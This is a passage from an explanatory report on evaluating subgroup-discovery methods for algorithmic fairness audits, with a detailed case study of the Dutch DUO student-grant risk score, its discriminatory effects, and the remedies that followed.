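The last column shows the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either group. Many studies report only this figure, called Jaccard similarity or intersection over union. It is the same for the first two segments, although the first misses half the harmed people and the second misses none. Low recall could leave harmed people out of a remedy, while low precision dilutes the disparity and makes it harder to confirm.

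Image studies often use precision-at-10, which checks only the ten records that fit a segment best. A segment could score 100% and still contain only ten of 400 planted members. Konforti and colleagues therefore add a second score that uses the whole segment. Studies also tend to match each planted group with the most similar segment returned. A program that returns many segments therefore has more chances of a good match, and false segments don't lower its score.

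### Image benchmarks

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large benchmark to test Domino, their clustering method. It has 1,235 settings, each with a data set, a model and at least one group for which the model performs badly. The data are photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The researchers created the weak groups in three ways:

- They made a group rare in the training data, at 1% to 10% of its class.
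- They tied the outcome to a misleading cue, as chest drains are tied to collapsed lungs.
- They gave wrong labels to 1% to 30% of a group's records.

Domino found only 36% of the planted groups, though this was about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs with rare or mislabelled groups, its average precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice the score of GEORGE, the next-best method. But where the model relied on a misleading cue, Domino did worse than a baseline that only sorted records by their true outcome and the model's decision.

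An early study of the same problem, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), tested what happens when a model has several weak groups at once. It is now mostly of historical interest. Plumb and colleagues first used computer-drawn pictures of simple shapes. Because they controlled everything in the pictures, they could verify that the model had no weak groups except those they had planted. They could then count both the planted groups that a discovery method missed and the false segments it reported, which matched no planted group. They later planted weak groups in a model trained on ordinary photographs.

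| Method | Drawn pictures: planted groups found | Drawn pictures: false segments | Photographs: planted groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered the required precision and recall from 80% to 50%. The methods also found a smaller share of the planted groups when a model had two or three such groups instead of one, often because they merged separate groups into one segment. The researchers had tuned each method on 20 practice settings where they knew the answers, but an auditor has no such settings to tune on.

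PlaneSpot, which came first in both tests, was Plumb and colleagues' own method. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared methods on 886 publicly available settings from Eyuboglu and colleagues. PlaneSpot usually came last, and the paper's own new method came first. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence for an auditor, particularly if the people who ran the comparison also designed the winning method.

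### Planted groups in decision data

Boxer and colleagues tested their conditional scan on 100 data sets based on COMPAS. They kept the defendants' recorded characteristics but generated new outcomes and predictions. In each data set, they picked a protected group at random, chose two other attributes, and included each value of those attributes with a probability of 50%. They made the predictions too high for members of the protected group who had the included values. A typical change added 1 to the log-odds, which raises a predicted risk of 20% to about 40%.

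Boxer and colleagues compared the scan with two other auditors, GerryFair (the linear auditor from Kearns and colleagues) and the multiaccuracy method from Kim and colleagues, both of which they had to modify to make them comparable. All four versions of the scan overlapped the planted groups more closely than either auditor did.

The test suited the scan because the planted groups were sets of attribute values, which the scan searches for, and the planted harm was a shift in the odds, which its score measures. When the harm covered the whole protected group, the multiaccuracy method did about as well as the scan, and so did GerryFair if the harm was in the predictions. Boxer and colleagues acknowledge that real bias may not follow neat sets of attribute values.

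A second experiment raised a group's true risk and predicted risk together, so the predictions stayed calibrated. The versions of the scan that compare people with the same outcome, as when comparing false positive rates, still reported this group. The versions that compare people with the same prediction did not, and neither did the competing methods. An auditor who accepts gaps caused by different base rates would call these reports false alarms, while one who wants equal false positive rates would call them correct.

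The choice of measure also decided the result in a test from *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model on Adult Census data and reversed its scores for a group of 54 people. Their main measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The reversal cut the group's ROC AUC from 0.90 to 0.10.

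SubROC searches for groups with a low ROC AUC and gives more weight to large groups with a balanced mix of outcomes. It put the planted group near the top of its list of ten, while a basic version without those weights missed it. With either of two other accuracy measures, no group on the list overlapped the planted one by even 10%.

#### Checking findings on separate records

Siegl and colleagues also ran a test that needs no planted group. They searched for groups in one part of each data set, then used another part to check whether performance was significantly worse on those groups than on random groups of the same size and mix of outcomes. The basic search returned the five groups with the lowest ROC AUC in each of five data sets, and only one of those 25 groups passed the check. On Adult Census, the five groups averaged 27 people, close to the minimum of 20.

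With the extra weights, 77 of the top 100 groups on Adult Census passed. On a data set of 30,000 credit records, 38 of 100 did. On the smallest data set, with 690 records, the search returned 41 groups and none passed.

Auditors can run this check on their own decision data. It shows how many of a method's findings hold up, but not how many harmed groups the method missed.

### Runs with no disparity

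Researchers also run each method on data without any disparity and count the false alarms, because a method that reports harm everywhere will find every planted group. Holstege and colleagues did this for clustering in the simulations described earlier. More runs give a more precise estimate of the false alarm rate. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.7 points with 1,000.

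Debelak used this design to compare FairTree with SliceLine. The simulated data came from a program that grades essays from 1 to 4. Debelak ran 1,000 data sets for each condition, each with five yes-or-no attributes and two groups of equal size. The table shows how often each method reported a problem when the groups were treated equally and when their average errors differed by 0.2 points.

| People | FairTree: no disparity | SliceLine: no disparity | FairTree: planted disparity | SliceLine: planted disparity |
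|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 94.3% | 11.1% | 94.7% |
| 200 | 2.7% | 76.0% | 42.8% | 78.0% |
| 500 | 3.1% | 25.6% | 93.5% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 3.2% | 100% | 13.8% |

With 100 people, SliceLine reported a problem in 94.7% of the data sets with a planted disparity, but it did so almost as often in data sets without one. With 1,000 people, its false alarms became rare, but it missed most of the planted disparities.

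SliceLine's formula explains this pattern. Debelak set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.9 in these runs, so a group containing half the people scores above zero if its average error is more than 11% above the overall average. Chance often produces such a gap among 100 people but seldom among 1,000. Debelak also tried a weight of 0.6, which raises the threshold to 67%, and SliceLine then reported no groups in any run.

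The comparison is somewhat unfair to SliceLine, which ranks groups but does not test them for significance. Debelak ran it without the permutation test from the previous section, which an auditor could add to control false alarms. The results therefore show that SliceLine's score is a poor way to tell whether a disparity is real, but its ranking may still be useful.

Debelak also varied the kind of disparity:

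- **Small groups:** In samples of 500 with a difference of 0.25 points, FairTree reported a problem in 90.8% of data sets when the affected group had 100 members and in 31.5% when it had 50. For SliceLine, the figures were 3.1% and 5.2%.
- **Age:** When the errors changed at age 15 among pupils aged 13 to 18, FairTree identified age as the cause every time and SliceLine did so 2% of the time. SliceLine needs bands, and Debelak had cut ages into quarters, so one band mixed pupils from both sides of the change.
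- **Related attributes:** In another test, the program penalised essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always reported a problem but identified the cause correctly in only 66% of data sets. SliceLine did so in 38%.

The last result matters to auditors because recorded characteristics are usually related to one another, so a method can correctly detect a disparity but link it to the wrong characteristic.

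A search can also fail a planting test because it finds a real problem instead of the planted one. When Debelak ran SliceLine on the banded Adult Census data described earlier, SliceLine missed the planted faults and returned men as the worst group. Debelak attributes this to an error that occurred naturally in the model, and Chung and colleagues had also found higher losses for men in that data. Eyuboglu and colleagues avoided the problem in some settings by simulating the model's predictions and scattering all other errors at random, so that there was probably no other problem group to find.

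### Hiding a known attribute

Another test is whether the search can recover a known disparity. The researcher removes a column such as sex, runs the search, and checks whether the worst segments contain unusually many women. Spotlight passed an informal version of this test when it found Black faces in poor light without race labels. The audit of Dutch student grants compared its clusters with outside statistics on migration background, as the next section describes.

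When sex is withheld from the search, the remaining columns limit what any method can recover. If they contain no information about sex, no method can use them to separate women from men. A researcher can check this by training a model to predict sex from those columns. If the model predicts sex well but the search doesn't recover the disparity, the problem is in the search method rather than the data.

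Finding a known group after hiding the attribute that defines it is only weak evidence that a method will find harms nobody has named. Many columns are proxies for sex or race, so a clustering program may partly separate people by sex or race whatever the system does. Caring for a relative might affect one column or none, so carers could be harder to find. The researcher also knows which group to expect and could keep changing the settings until it appears. A stricter test would fix the settings first, hide many attributes one at a time, including obscure ones, and report every failure.

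### Repeating the search on resampled data

A useful method should return similar groups when the data change slightly. To test this, researchers draw bootstrap samples, repeat the whole search on each, and measure the overlap between the resulting groups. If two runs each return 300 people and share 240, the overlap is 240 of the 360 people returned by at least one run, or 67%.

A few extreme runs can distort the average result of a subgroup search. León and Anderson repeated subgroup searches on resampled data from simulated clinical trials and computed a confidence interval for the treatment effect in each group found. Occasionally the search chose a tiny group with very few recorded events, which made the interval very wide. The average interval length was 82.0 for one search method and 408.3 for another, while the medians were 1.70 and 1.75. A search restricted to a fixed family of groups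 did not have this problem. Researchers who test stability should therefore report the size of the group found in each run as well as the averages.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) recommends two further checks for trees used to find patients whose risk a clinical model misestimates. The first is to assign new patients to the groups the tree found and compare each group's measured error with the error the tree predicted. The second is to leave out the smallest groups, a few at a time, to see whether the overall pattern depends on them.

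A segment can be stable across bootstrap samples and still be wrong, just as it can across repeated seeds. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original people, so a chance pattern in the original data tends to reappear. A program that returned everyone under 35 in every run would be perfectly stable, even if the system harmed only the part-time workers among them.

### Asking people to use the results

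A person has to describe in words what a cluster of images or letters contains. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can do this. The study is now dated, since it used a small image model and two methods from 2022.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each looked at 12 sets of 20 photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Domino or PlaneSpot had produced some of the sets, and others were random samples of the model's mistakes. For each set, participants described the kind of photograph on which the model did badly.

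Johnson and colleagues then collected photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on its photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
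| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. The methods select mistakes, so a segment can consist entirely of one kind of photograph and still be misleading about how well the model handles that kind. If a model correctly recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people, a search could collect the other 10%, and the model would appear to fail on all such photographs.

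Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each set. Their descriptions all matched for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot sets, and all differed for 30%.

These results come from students looking at everyday objects, so they don't show how well a caseworker would interpret a cluster of benefit claims. An audit office could run the same test on its own data by asking several caseworkers to describe each cluster independently, and then measuring the false positive rate among other claimants who fit each description.

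### Comparing a search with a fixed grid

Most published comparisons are between search programs. *Divisi* (2025), for example, compares its search for rules with a lattice search and finds that the lattice search is much slower when the minimum group size is small. Few evaluations address whether a search finds more harm than a well-chosen fixed grid would with the same number of records, which an auditor also needs to know.

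Aslam and colleagues compared demographic groups in face images with finer groups that also take lighting and image quality into account. Finer groups almost always produce a larger worst gap. Without a planted group, whose disparity is known in advance, the researchers could not measure how much of the extra gap was real.

A fair comparison could work like this:

1. Take real decision records with known outcomes, and simulate decisions that treat everyone equally.
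2. Ask people who know the field to write a fixed grid, without telling them where the harm will be.
3. Plant harms of several kinds. Some should match a category in the grid, some should follow an unexpected combination of attributes, and some should have irregular boundaries that no method in the comparison can describe exactly. Include runs with no harm and runs where only the base rates differ.
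4. Give both methods the same records. The grid can use all of them for testing, while the search must divide them between discovery and confirmation.
5. Hold both methods to the same false alarm rate, such as 5%.
6. Repeat the process many times at several sample sizes, and report precision, recall and missed groups separately for each kind of harm.

A calculation based on the earlier example shows why the kind of harm matters. In that example, a group of 400 has a refusal rate of 30%, against 20% for everyone else. The grid has 14 categories, and the search again carries five segments forward to confirmation. The grid and the search both use one-sided tests with a Bonferroni correction.

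| Where the harmed group lies | Chance that the grid flags it | Chance that the search confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| It is one of the grid's categories | 98% | At most 85% |
| It is a fifth of a category of 2,000 people | 33% | At most 85% |

The grid does better in the first case because it tests all 400 members, while the search has about 200 in its confirmation sample. In the second case, the refusal rate for the whole category is only 22%, so the grid usually misses the harm. Even when it flags the category, four-fifths of the people in it are treated normally. The search reaches 85% only if it finds exactly the right group in the discovery sample, and a comparison of this kind would measure how often that happens.

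The best method overall would depend on how often real harms fall outside a sensible grid of subgroups, and tests with planted groups cannot measure this. Researchers could estimate it from past audits by checking how many confirmed harms the usual protected categories would have revealed.

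## From a flagged segment to a finding of harm: the Dutch student-grant audit

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant than those who live at home. Some claimed the larger grant while still living with their parents, so the agency that pays it, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), had inspectors visit students' addresses. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk score to help choose whom to visit. In June 2023, journalists reported that the students accused of wrongly claiming the larger grant overwhelmingly had a migration background. Lawyers had told the journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had defended against DUO had such a background, according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) by Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO hired to examine the checks.

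National statistics later showed which students the score affected most, so a clustering program's findings can be compared with the score's actual effects.

### How DUO scored a student

Holstege and colleagues give the formula:

$$\text{risk score} = R_1 \times (R_2 + R_3)$$

$R_1$ depends on the type of education, and $R_2$ depends on the student's age and distance from their parents' address. $R_3$ adds at most 30 points for certain mismatches between the ages in DUO's records and the municipality's. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

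Take a 21-year-old who lives 7 kilometres from their parents and has no mismatch in the records. $R_2$ is 55 and $R_3$ is zero, so the type of education decides the rating:

| Education | $R_1$ | Score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower vocational (MBO 1-2) | 1.2 | 66 | Yes |
| Upper vocational (MBO 3-4) | 1.1 | 61 | Yes |
| Higher professional (HBO) | 1.0 | 55 | No |
| University (WO) | 0.8 | 44 | No |

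DUO employees then worked down the list from the highest score and decided whom to visit.

In a March 2024 letter to parliament, the Dutch education ministry stressed that the model never used nationality or other data on origin and involved no artificial intelligence (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024). DUO had checked in 2019 whether the model discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had also considered indirect effects.

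### Three clusters of students

Holstege and colleagues applied hierarchical bias-aware clustering to the students who received the grant in 2014. They measured harm by the share of students rated high risk. They left out 34,050 students whose risk rating was unknown, for example because DUO did not know how far away their parents lived. The program divided the remaining 214,599 students into three clusters.

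| Cluster | Students | Main characteristics | High risk, confirmation sample | High risk, everyone else | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University, far from parents | 3.4% | 25.6% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Higher professional education | 18.9% | 20.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | Vocational education, near parents | 49.5% | 14.0% | 41% |

The gap for cluster 3 is 35.5 percentage points. The last column counts students who were born outside Europe or have a parent who was.

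The 2019 data gave a similar result with two clusters. DUO's rule rated 46.34% of students in one cluster and 17.29% in the other as high risk, a gap of 29.05 percentage points. (The paper's table prints 22.19, which repeats a figure from 2014.) An estimated 36% of students in the first cluster and 14% in the second had a non-European background.

Holstege and colleagues had no records of individual students' backgrounds, so they estimated the share of each background in each cluster from aggregate data. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the share of students with each background for every combination of education, age and distance. Students with the same combination always belong to the same cluster, so the estimates should be close to the true shares. Errors come mainly from the office rounding its counts to the nearest ten and withholding results for groups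 smaller than ten.

The clusters depended on the settings. An earlier run, described in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), required at least 25,000 students in each cluster. Its worst cluster had 27,196 students, all in upper vocational education, and 53% of them were rated high risk. It therefore included no lower vocational students, although the formula gives them the highest factor and Algorithm Audit found a strong link between lower vocational education and a non-European background. An auditor who investigated only that cluster would have missed some of the students most affected.

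### Would a table have been enough?

The program clustered students by education, age and distance, the same three characteristics that determined their scores. Clusters that differed in these characteristics were almost bound to differ in their risk ratings. The significance test therefore confirmed a difference that was predictable from the formula.

With four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands, there are only 160 combinations. An auditor could calculate the score for each one. Without the adjustment for mismatched ages, exactly 80 of the 160 are high risk:

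| Distance from parents | High-risk combinations, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Same postcode | 20 |
| Up to 1 km | 19 |
| 1 to 2 km | 18 |
| 2 to 5 km | 13 |
| 5 to 10 km | 9 |
| 10 to 20 km | 1 |
| 20 to 50 km | 0 |
| 50 to 500 km | 0 |

Within 2 kilometres, all students are rated high risk except some university students aged 23 or over. Beyond 20 kilometres, no combination is high risk. The clusters hide this pattern because they mix students with high and low ratings. Even in the worst cluster, only about half the students were high risk.

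Adding the national statistics to the table would let an auditor compare students by background directly. The clusters give a less accurate answer. If the rule had rated students of every background as high risk equally often within each cluster, the figures above imply that it would have given that rating to about 27% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others, a ratio of 1.5. Algorithm Audit found that the true ratio, compared with students of Dutch origin, was 2.0. The comparison groups differ slightly, but much of the disparity was evidently within the clusters.

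For this rule, the table would have worked better than clustering. Clustering is more useful when a system uses dozens of columns or the auditor cannot see the rule, but the Dutch audit did not test it under those conditions. All seven researchers worked at some point for Algorithm Audit, which publishes the clustering tool, so an independent test on a more complicated system would be valuable.

The clusters alone showed only that the rule gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents, as its designers intended. Combined with the national statistics, that pattern was evidence of indirect discrimination.

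### What happened after the score

Employees' choices after the scoring widened the disparity, so an audit of the score alone would have missed most of it. Algorithm Audit found that employees selected students with a non-European background for a home visit 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. The ratio was 5.5 among students rated high risk and 1.8 among those rated low risk.

Part of the explanation may be that distance counted twice. Employees had instructions to look for students in situations such as being registered with relatives or close to their parents, and to skip student houses. In 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice among individual employees but did not investigate how the disparity at this stage arose.

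Nobody knows whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. Holstege and colleagues had outcomes for only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the two years they studied, about 1%, all of whom had gone through DUO's manual review. In 2014, 86.3% of the 1,240 students whom DUO found to have misused the grant had a non-European background, compared with 22% of all recipients. Algorithm Audit attributes this difference largely to excessive checking, since DUO could find misuse only among the students it checked.

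DUO had also checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found misuse rates of 3.6% (about 14 students) and 3.8% (about 11). If the 2014 sample matched the population, about 85 of the students in it had a non-European background. By the earlier formula for minimum segment size, an auditor would need roughly 200 such students to detect even a doubled rate of misuse.

One finding largely holds despite the missing outcomes. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found no misuse. If more of them had misused the grant, the group would contain fewer honest students, and the rate of needless visits among them would be even higher. A difference in misuse might explain why DUO visited the group more often, but it would not reduce the burden on its honest members.

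### From disadvantage to discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, even if no one intended it. Holstege and colleagues explain that, under EU law, indirect discrimination can be justified if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

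Preventing misuse of public money is a legitimate aim, and the best argument for DUO's process was its success rate. In 2014, 38.9% of its targeted checks found misuse. At that rate, inspectors would find 100 cases in about 257 visits, 157 of them to students who had done nothing wrong. Random checks with a 3.6% success rate would require nearly 2,800 visits to find the same number, almost all of them to honest students.

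But the success rate describes the whole process, including the employees' choices, and does not show that each criterion helped. Algorithm Audit tested the criteria on the random samples:

- **Age:** It found no adequate evidence that misuse differed between the age bands.
- **Education:** Misuse differed significantly between types of education in 2014 but not in 2017.
- **Distance:** Some distance bands had a consistent link with misuse, which offered some support for using distance if DUO defined the bands more carefully.

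These samples contained about 25 cases of misuse in total, so they could easily have missed a real effect of age or education. This counts against DUO, because an organisation has to demonstrate any justification it relies on. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a second letter from that November, concludes that no justification existed. DUO had neither based the selection on validated research nor evaluated it properly afterwards.

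The Dutch data protection authority agreed. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reports that the authority found no objective justification for the criteria and therefore considered DUO's processing of personal data unlawful. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* dates the authority's report to 11 November 2024 and says the authority found a violation of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

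The official findings centred on migration background, but the rule also directly scored age, which is a protected attribute. An auditor should therefore examine the inputs themselves as well as the groups they may be proxies for.

### Learning who is affected without collecting sensitive data

The ministry apologised in March 2024, before it had any figures on students' own backgrounds. It relied on an investigation by the consultancy PwC that used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood as a proxy. When the ministry received the national statistics, it concluded that the disparity was probably larger than PwC's work had suggested, although the two methods are not directly comparable. This fits Wang and colleagues' warning that a weak proxy can understate bias.

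For the national statistics, DUO sent its records to Statistics Netherlands, which linked them to data on country of birth and parents' origins and returned totals for 1,401 groups. Neither DUO nor Algorithm Audit received data on any individual student's background. Other auditors could copy this arrangement where a statistics office holds suitable data. They would have to say in advance which groups to count, so the method is better suited to checking a segment than to searching for one.

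An organisation that wants to collect sensitive data itself must comply with the GDPR's restrictions. The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias, mentioned earlier, comes from the text adopted in 2024. Amendments can change its wording and application dates, so auditors should check the current version before relying on it.

The exception may also not cover a system like DUO's, because it belongs to a law on artificial intelligence and the ministry maintains that DUO's rule was not AI. If the ministry is right, auditors would have fewer legal options when examining a simple formula than a trained model, even though the formula could do as much harm.

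The GDPR's restrictions also do not match the characteristics that equality law protects. They leave out age and sex but cover trade union membership, which the EU's equality directives do not protect.

### Groups that no law names

Every rule for choosing whom to check will treat some segments much worse than others. DUO's formula put 80 combinations entirely in the high-risk group and 80 entirely outside it. A critic can therefore object that finding a badly treated segment means little, because some group always fares worst and a search over enough columns can place almost anybody in such a group. Vocational students aged 23 or 24 who live 1.5 kilometres from their parents, for example, share no history of exclusion, so it is unclear why they should have a claim as a group.

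One answer is that the claim can belong to each person instead of the group. Anyone who is investigated is owed a sound reason. The ministry accepted something like this when it expressed regret that DUO had checked vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents more often than the evidence could support. That criticism applies equally to students of Dutch origin. On this view, a segment suggests that a system may be using a bad reason, and if the reason is good, the people in the segment have no complaint.

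This answer gives too little protection when a criterion predicts misuse reasonably well but heavily affects a disadvantaged group. In that case, discrimination law also requires the organisation to show that no less harmful method would work.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* describes an alternative to equality, which is to require that a system perform well enough for everyone. Suppose an agency promises to visit no more than 5% of the honest students in any group. Some group will still have the highest rate, but every group can be within the limit. The weakness of this standard is that it allows large gaps below the limit, such as visits to 0.5% of honest students in one group and 4.5% in another.

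The same paper proposes a principle of "minimal justice", under which the standard must not be lower for groups that have suffered discrimination or structural injustice. Unlike minimal justice, prioritarianism, a theory of distributive justice, gives those groups extra weight, because it holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Either principle gives an auditor a reason to look first at segments that overlap with disadvantaged groups, even if the segments have no name.

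People disagree about which disadvantages should count as discrimination. Amnesty International's briefing *Netherlands* concludes that DUO's system discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race. Vocational students might have a stronger claim if the recognized grounds of discrimination include social class.

The legal case is clearest when an unnamed segment overlaps with a protected group, as DUO's did. Holstege and colleagues note that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also guarantees equality before the law without naming particular grounds. They cite no ruling that applies this guarantee to a segment found by a program, so auditors should not assume that a court would. It is safest to call the difference an unexplained disparity until someone has examined the reasons for it and the segment's overlap with protected groups.

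### What to do after a segment is confirmed

Suppose the benefits office has confirmed on new records that its model wrongly flags 21% of honest part-time workers under 35, compared with 10% of honest claimants overall. The remaining work might go like this:

1. **Describe the segment.** Record its size and false positive rate, and find out which of the model's inputs produce the extra flags.
2. **Look for proxies.** Find out which protected groups are overrepresented. If most of the part-time workers are women, the model may be disadvantaging women without using their sex.
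3. **Check the justification.** Use random checks to test whether working hours really help to predict incorrect claims, and whether another criterion would work as well with less harm.
4. **Consult the people affected.** They may know, for example, that employers report irregular wages late, which makes honest claims look inconsistent.
5. **Decide on repair.** Change the model or stop using it, and identify past decisions that need correcting.
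6. **Audit again.** Test the whole new process on new claims, including any steps that employees carry out.

Published research can help with the second step even if the office has no sensitive data. The ministry's March letter mentions a 2020 national report that found that adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents, on average, than people without a migration background. The report gave DUO a reason to question its use of distance, although it did not cover students specifically.

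#### Consultation

In April 2024, the ministry wrote to about 5,000 people whom inspectors had visited and invited them to talk. Only 83 of them, less than 2%, attended the eleven meetings. Their accounts may not be typical, but they raised problems that could not be detected from the risk scores. Some had felt defenceless against the government. They understood why DUO carried out checks but objected to how inspectors had behaved. As a result, the ministry and DUO decided to change the guidelines for home visits.

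#### Repair

In its November 2024 letter, the ministry announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand from 2012 to June 2023 that followed from the old selection process. It expected this to affect 10,000 students and cost €61 million, including €14 million for administration. A court had ruled two weeks earlier that DUO could not use the evidence from one student's visit, because it had selected the student through a discriminatory process.

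The reversal covers students of every background, including some who misused the grant. The ministry called this undesirable but saw no alternative, because DUO had no other evidence and could no longer check where students had lived years before.

Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), sent to parliament that April, accepts that the state is also liable for the damage. It sets out these offers:

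| Group | Approximate number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited, no penalty | 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited and penalised | 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited in the 2009–2012 pilots | Up to 4,000 | The same amounts, if they come forward |

The €500 is for non-financial damage, so the state treats the visit itself as a harm, even for people who lost no money. An auditor who counted only fines would have missed these 12,000 people.

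The ministry expects compensation to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and aims to finish in 2030. With the reversals, the total cost of this simple rule comes to €141 million. DUO will run the compensation scheme itself, although some former students questioned whether it could judge their claims objectively.

#### The next audit

DUO has selected students at random since June 2023, but the ministry does not see this as a permanent solution because random checks find little misuse. In April 2026, the ministry was still working with DUO on a new process. It has promised to test possible criteria for correlation with migration background and other characteristics, to have independent experts review the new algorithm, and to repeat these checks periodically once the algorithm is in use.

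The random checks should help with that work because they select students without using a risk score. But with a misuse rate below 4%, a thousand visits will find fewer than 40 cases, so DUO may need several years of checks before it can tell which criteria are justified.
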